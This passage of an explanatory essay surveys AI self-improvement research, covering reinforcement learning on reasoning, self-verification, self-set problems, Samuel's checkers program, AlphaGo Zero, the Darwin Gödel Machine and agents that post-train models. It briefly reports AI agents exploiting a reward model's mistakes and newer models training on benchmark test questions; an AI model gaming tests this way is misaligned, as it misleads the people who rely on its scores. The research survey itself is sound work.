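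For easier problems, the base model's own abilities seem to be enough. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model, always choosing its most probable next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. These were not hard cases, since its average success rate was 23.5 per cent per attempt. Much of the gain came from learning to format answers properly, though longer training also produced a modest improvement in reasoning.

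Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the decisions that separate a trained model from its base model. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. Only about 4 per cent of the tokens came from the trained model, but pass@1 rose to 18.4 per cent, about nine-tenths of the gain from training.

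Some of those choices were as simple as the first word. The trained model often began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised pass@1 to 13.2 per cent. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often before checking its work. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" according to a fixed rule, pass@1 fell to 4.5 per cent. Training had apparently made the model better at placing "Wait" where it was useful.

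With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model were almost equal, at 61.6 and 61.4 per cent. The mixture of the two reached 67.5 per cent. This suggests that the trained model's choices are useful, even though losing some of the base model's variety leaves it with no advantage in its own pass@256. The mixture's lead was statistically reliable over the trained model but not over the base model. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never have found.

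Together, these experiments support Yue and colleagues' claim that ordinary training on single problems mostly improves performance within a budget. They don't support a general rule that a model can never go beyond its base. A model that only rarely succeeds at a new combination of skills can learn to do it reliably, then use it in a harder combination.

### Feedback, coverage and scale

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers how far an agent could improve if nothing entered from outside after the start. He argues that it could master any capability under three conditions:

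- *Feedback.* The agent gets informative signals about how well it is doing, and these stay in line with what an outside observer wants.
- *Coverage.* The agent keeps generating experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- *Scale.* The agent has enough memory and computing power.

His example is a system that contains an agent, a proof checker and a list of mathematical conjectures. The agent earns a point for each new proof that passes, and it can invent smaller theorems to use later. Eventually it might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Whatever it proved would follow from the axioms it started with, so the system's stored capacity would not have grown. But the agent would have gone from proving almost nothing to being a great mathematician.

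Reinforcement learning on maths problems has reliable feedback because answers can be checked against a key. But the model learns only from solutions it happens to produce, and these become less varied as it concentrates on a few successful approaches. More computing power can help by allowing more attempts at each problem during training. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32, pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k tries) improved slightly at large k but remained below the base model's.

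Without an answer key, feedback becomes the harder condition to meet. Schaul points out that human judgements match what people want but come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate those judgements can be part of the system, but an agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

### When a model checks its own answers

A model could also supply its own feedback. This is useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as it often is. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051. A model can also compare several finished answers, or test an answer by a different method from the one that produced it.

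Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly. When it checks its answers, it accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 24 correct and 14 wrong, so about 63 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. If it learns to answer as it did in the accepted cases, its accuracy rises to about 63 per cent.

A model can be trained on those of its own answers that it judges correct. If it accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b. For a model that starts with 30 per cent of its answers correct and accepts correct answers four times as often as wrong ones, the odds go from 3:7 to 12:7 and then to 48:7, which is 87 per cent. If a and b are equal, accuracy doesn't improve. The calculation assumes that the model checks its answers equally well in each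 round. If it accepts a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one, say 90 per cent of the time, the wrong answer's share will grow faster than the correct one's.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this difference between generating and verifying on school maths problems. A negative gap means that selecting answers by the model's own checks makes them worse. With one method of checking, the relative gap in one family of models was −1.6 per cent for the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, 7.5 per cent for 7 billion, −6.1 per cent for 14 billion and 4.6 per cent for 72 billion. A different method gave the 14-billion-parameter model a positive gap of 1.8 per cent. These models are old now, but the results show that a bigger model isn't automatically a better judge of its own work. Judges overlooked inserted errors in 2026, which suggests that the difficulty remains.

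Another 2024 paper, *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offers a theory of how self-checking could help through *sharpening*, in which the model shifts towards responses it is already more certain about. One way to do this is to raise each response's probability to a power and rescale. If a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and a wrong one 40 per cent, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 84 and 16 per cent. If the model already favours the wrong answer, sharpening makes that answer more likely.

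Finding the responses that a model is most certain about can take a lot of computation, because a promising first word may lead to a poor solution. The paper therefore says that models can have "hidden knowledge", and that training can store the results of the search so the model doesn't have to repeat it. This makes the successor faster without adding to its stored capacity, as with the chess program that keeps the evaluations from its earlier searches.

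Zhang and colleagues tested whether sharpening explains the gains from reinforcement learning. They used an approximate method that favours responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. On a standard maths benchmark, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. On the harder AIME problems it gave no consistent benefit. The method also had trouble with long solutions and often ended in repetition, so a better version might produce larger gains. The result suggests that the answer key provided information that was missing from the model's own confidence.

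### A model that sets its own problems

A model that runs out of useful problems will stop improving, however good its feedback is. *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)* argues that choosing problems is itself a hard search. A model can fairly easily tell which questions it finds difficult, but it must also recognise which of them would develop an ability it needs.

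In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system that makes up its own programming exercises. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that reverses a list turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs.

1. The model proposes an exercise after seeing some of its earlier ones, with instructions to make it different.
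2. Python, a programming language, runs the proposed program and records the correct output. The system rejects programs that fail, use certain risky functions or give different results when run twice.
3. The model tries to solve the exercise, and Python checks the answer.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for proposing exercises of suitable difficulty.

The proposer gets no reward for an exercise that the model always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is the share of attempts that fail, so an exercise solved on two of eight attempts gets 0.75. This steers the model towards problems it can only just solve, where *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found real gains.

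A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming improved from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on three programming benchmarks. It also rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on six maths benchmarks, although the additional training used only programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems written by people. Zhao and colleagues scored a single answer to each question, so these figures do not show whether the base model could have found the same answers in 256 attempts.

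The system used no outside collection of exercises, but it began with a model trained on a vast amount of text and code. The researchers chose the three kinds of exercise, wrote the instructions and designed the rewards. They also supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it. The overall gain depended heavily on the starting model. It was 5.7 points for a programming model with 3 billion parameters and about 13 for one with 14 billion, but only 3.2 for a general Llama model with 8 billion.

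Python was the most important outside component during training. In Schaul's terms, it can belong to the closed system because it is a fixed program that collects no new facts about the world, but it is separate from the agent that learns. With a complete description of Python's rules and unlimited time, the model could work out every result by hand, so in that sense Python adds nothing to its stored capacity. Python gives the model quick and reliable answers, which the model's own checks often fail to provide, but only to questions about what programs do. Finding out whether a medicine works, for example, would require data from patients.

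## Builders surpassed by what they built

People have been losing games to their own programs since the 1950s, and some programs now rewrite their own code or train other models. Four questions help compare these cases: what the builder could not do, what it knew about the design, what came from outside the builder, and whether the builder gained the ability before the product did.

### Samuel's checkers program

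Ashby argued in 1952 that a machine could outplay its designer by varying its play and keeping what worked. Around the same time, Arthur Samuel of IBM began writing a checkers program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of practice, to play better than the person who had programmed it.

The program looked a few moves ahead, as Deep Blue later did, and scored the positions it reached. Each score was a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the count of pieces, but did not say how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad. The program used 16 of them at a time. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 features out of 38, before setting any weights.

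To learn, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta.

1. Alpha looked ahead from the current position and compared the result with the score it had given an earlier position. If the earlier score now seemed too low, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had raised it and less to those that had lowered it. If the score seemed too high, Alpha did the opposite.
2. When a feature kept proving a poor guide, Alpha replaced it with one from the reserve list.
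3. If Alpha won the game, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After about three defeats, Alpha set its largest weight to zero, in case it was stuck.

This works because looking ahead makes even a crude score more reliable, so the program could use its own look-ahead as a teacher.

Over the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play improved erratically. Samuel then made several changes, such as replacing features less often, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Opponents had called the program "tricky but beatable" during the first series, and by the end of that series they thought it better than an average player, though it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Play at this level is good enough to beat a programmer who plays moderately well, but it is far from expert.

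Samuel knew every instruction in the program but not which weights it would learn. He could not program some ideas that experts seemed to use, because he could not define them, and he found no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own features. It therefore stayed within the language he gave it, as Fodor would have predicted. Samuel also fixed the goal. If he had reversed the sign of the piece count, the program would have become better at giving its pieces away.

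### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. The network starts with random settings and improves in a loop.

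1. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
2. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual winner. The new network then guides the next round of searches.

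The training minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the gap between the result z and the forecast v. The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from the search probabilities π. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised processors to the older version's 48. A second, larger network trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same method but also drew on human games, 89 games to 11.

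Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to imitate strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its own first day of training. AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard corner sequences for itself and came to favor some new ones. It was surprisingly slow to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

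Its designers could not play at this level before or after they built it. They knew the whole learning procedure but not what the network would learn from it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a more general version of the method, AlphaZero, also reached superhuman play in chess and shogi within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Zero also produced a simple line of successors, because each network helped to train the next. A network finds better moves when it searches ahead, and its successor learns to find those moves without searching. Search still made the final network much stronger. Its Elo rating was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

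As with Deep Blue, the builders made and tested a better player without foreseeing its moves, and an AI parent could do the same. Running the program by hand was impractical for the human builders, but an AI parent with its successor's code and enough memory might be able to run it and play just as well. Neither program could design another program. People wrote the learning algorithms, and playing games did not change them. In Chalmers's terms, the programs' ability at the game, G, rose far above their builders', but there was no G′, the best player they could create by redesigning the learning method.

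### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-improvement because its agents edit their own code. It replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent made up of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The first scaffold had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

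1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's test results and code, then writes an instruction to add one feature.
3. The parent carries out the instruction by editing a copy of its own code, which becomes the successor.
4. The successor attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more.
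5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. This benchmark tests whether agents can repair real Python software. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Some of the gain on the 50 tasks was probably luck, since the best agent was picked from many.

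Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so better agents never became editors. In the other, the system kept no archive, and each agent built on the latest working version. Both did worse than the full system. The archive helped because two steps on the path to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, and a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that path.

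In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found two flaws in the benchmark. Some of its problems had appeared in leading models' training data, and at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems checked had tests that reject correct solutions. Leaked answers alone cannot explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the first and last agents used the same model. But a better scaffold might help a model use answers it has memorised, so the score is a poor measure of how well the agent would repair unfamiliar software. The transfer to Polyglot is better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent there, about twice the original agent's score.

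### New capability or better use of the old

Nobody retrained the language model during these runs. The first agent could have written every tool its descendants wrote, given unlimited time, so its stored capacity hardly changed. It could not have worked out how each design would score on the benchmark, and that information came from outside, through the tests.

Some of the improvement came from extra effort. One new feature had the agent attempt a task several times and a model choose the best attempt. As with pass@k, extra attempts can raise a score without adding ability. But the model choosing between them had no answer key, so the extra attempts probably explain only part of the gain.

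Other changes removed obstacles. The original editing tool could only show or replace whole files, but a later version could work on particular lines. Such tools can help other models too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they scored 23.0 and 33.0 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet evidently had abilities that it could not use with the original scaffold.

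Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, suggest that rewriting the scaffold can let an agent solve more tasks, but that a frozen model eventually limits the gains. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. They did find that adding agents does not easily overcome the limit. When 30 agents from one family of models attempted 55 tasks, most of the agents failed on the same 23.

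The Darwin Gödel Machine built successors that perform better, mainly by making better use of a model that people had trained. This is still self-improvement if capability means performance within a budget, though the later agents may have used more computing time per task.

### Do better agents make better improvers?

A line of agents could improve faster and faster if each one were better than the last at improving agents. The fixed-editor control for the Darwin Gödel Machine suggested that the editor's improvement matters, since the control's gains soon tapered off. *SelfSearch* (2026) found a much smaller effect. When the original agent made every edit, the average score was only 1.7 percentage points lower in a system using a GPT model and 2.9 points lower in one using DeepSeek. Withholding all records of earlier attempts from the editor lowered the score by about as much. In SelfSearch,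 most of the gain came from accumulating edits, regardless of which agent made them.

The original system could improve its coding but not the fixed procedure that decided what to work on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made that procedure editable too. The agents added a memory and a way to track their performance. An improver evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards was also good at producing agents that grade mathematics, which is evidence that it had become better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement, and the agents' language models stayed frozen.

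*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores among the successors. Its agent can learn from single failures, from comparing its own attempts at different tasks, and from comparing its attempt with that of an agent from another branch. When two branches contribute, neither hides its code from the other, unlike in Alexander's two-parent escape. The underlying model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was again frozen. The agent's score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot and from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

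These figures are hard to compare with those of other systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7 per cent on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks for another descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but that system used a different model. Mendel's 10-point gain on SWE-bench amounts to only six tasks and could include a good deal of luck. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an unchanged agent repeatedly on 40 coding tasks, and its score shifted by 5.0, 7.5 and 12.5 points. The gain of more than 40 points on Polyglot is much harder to attribute to luck.

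Li and colleagues also compared the results of several self-improvement methods with this background noise. With DeepSeek, seven of nine results exceeded it, but the pattern did not hold for two other models.

### Agents that train models

A frozen model limits all of these agents, so the next step is to let agents train the model itself. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a base model, ten hours and one powerful graphics processor, and must train the model to do better on a benchmark. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 of these runs in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. The agents could prepare data, run the training and repair errors, and on average they improved the models on all seven benchmarks.

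The agents almost never changed strategy between training runs. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive runs (2.1 per cent) differed in the training algorithm, the source of data or the order of stages. Their initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually adjusted all of a model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex usually adjusted a small number of them.

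Lim and colleagues divide an agent's shortfall into points lost through its choice of strategy and points lost in execution. If the best strategy could reach a score of 80, the agent's chosen strategy could reach 65, and the agent gets 60, then the choice of strategy accounts for 15 of the lost points and execution for 5. An agent that only refines its first strategy can recover at most the 5 points lost in execution.

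They then tested several kinds of help for an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, as it trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Without help, the agent closed 48.6 per cent of the gap between the base model and the version its developers had trained. With a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent to review its work, it closed 75.1 per cent. But it accepted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy.

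When a person told the agent to switch to a particular strategy midway, it made the change and did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When told only to reconsider, it kept to its original plan every time. The researchers chose the alternatives and when to suggest them, and tried this on only one run per benchmark, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They used Opus 4.6 because newer models gave erratic results or trained on test questions. Training on test questions could also mislead any parent agent that relies on tests to judge its successor.

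The agent in these controlled experiments was far more capable than the model it trained, so it did not build a successor better than itself, but it did show some of the skills needed to do so. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that combines both approaches by changing a model's parameters and its scaffold.

### Laboratory records

AI companies already use their models to help build new ones. By Anthropic's own measurements, its models could make a piece of training code run about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. That figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company has also said it has found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI.

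These figures are compatible because the 52 refers to the speed of the code, not of the researchers. If running such code took 40 per cent of a project's time, making it 52 times faster would shorten the project to about 61 per cent of its original length, making research about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant code could not double the pace, because the other 60 per cent would remain. Similarly, leading a quarter of the work does not mean the work gets done faster, or that people could not have done it.

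All these figures come from a company that sells the models, and outsiders cannot easily check them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from OpenAI, which advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page document describing GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and risks does not mention this.

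In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

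The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering were too pessimistic, expecting errors that the agents could not resolve. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach. This resembles the reluctance to change strategy that Lim and colleagues found.

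A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar difficulties with one of the questions. The evidence is limited to two projects, and the authors knew they were grading AI work on their own questions. Kirgis and colleagues also note that much AI development may consist of improving results on clear measures, which agents do better than open-ended research.

### Successors, people, data and hardware

| Case | What the builder could not do | What it knew about the design | What came from outside | Did the builder gain the ability first? |
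|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | Play checkers as well as the program, by Samuel's account | Every instruction, but not the final weights | The rules and some human opponents | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | Play go at that level | The learning procedure, but not what the network would learn | The rules | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Solve as many coding tasks | The scaffold's code, but not how well it would work | The language model, the tests and the rules for selection | No, but it could run the new code |
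| Agents training a small model | Nothing that the small model could do | The training method, but not the resulting parameters | The base model, data, hardware and sometimes advice | Yes |
| New laboratory models | Match the new model on some tasks | The training method and test results, but little about how the network works | New data, hardware and human ideas | Unclear, because people and AI build them together |

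The Darwin Gödel Machine is the only case here in which an agent surpassed the agent that built it and then built successors of its own. It is also the easiest case to interpret, because the model, tests and selection rules stayed the same while the scaffold changed. The gain came from the successive agents, although people supplied the parts that stayed the same.

Help from the previous model is only one possible reason a laboratory's new model is better. Others are more data, a larger network, better chips and ideas from human researchers. If a company doubled its computing power and let AI write most of its code in the same year, no one could tell from the quality of the next model how much the AI had contributed.

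A fairer test would give two similar teams the same data, hardware and time, and let only one of them use the current model. The difference between the models they built would show how much the current model contributed. A third group, made up only of AI agents, would show what it could do alone. Each group would need to run several projects, because one good idea can make more difference than a year of routine work.
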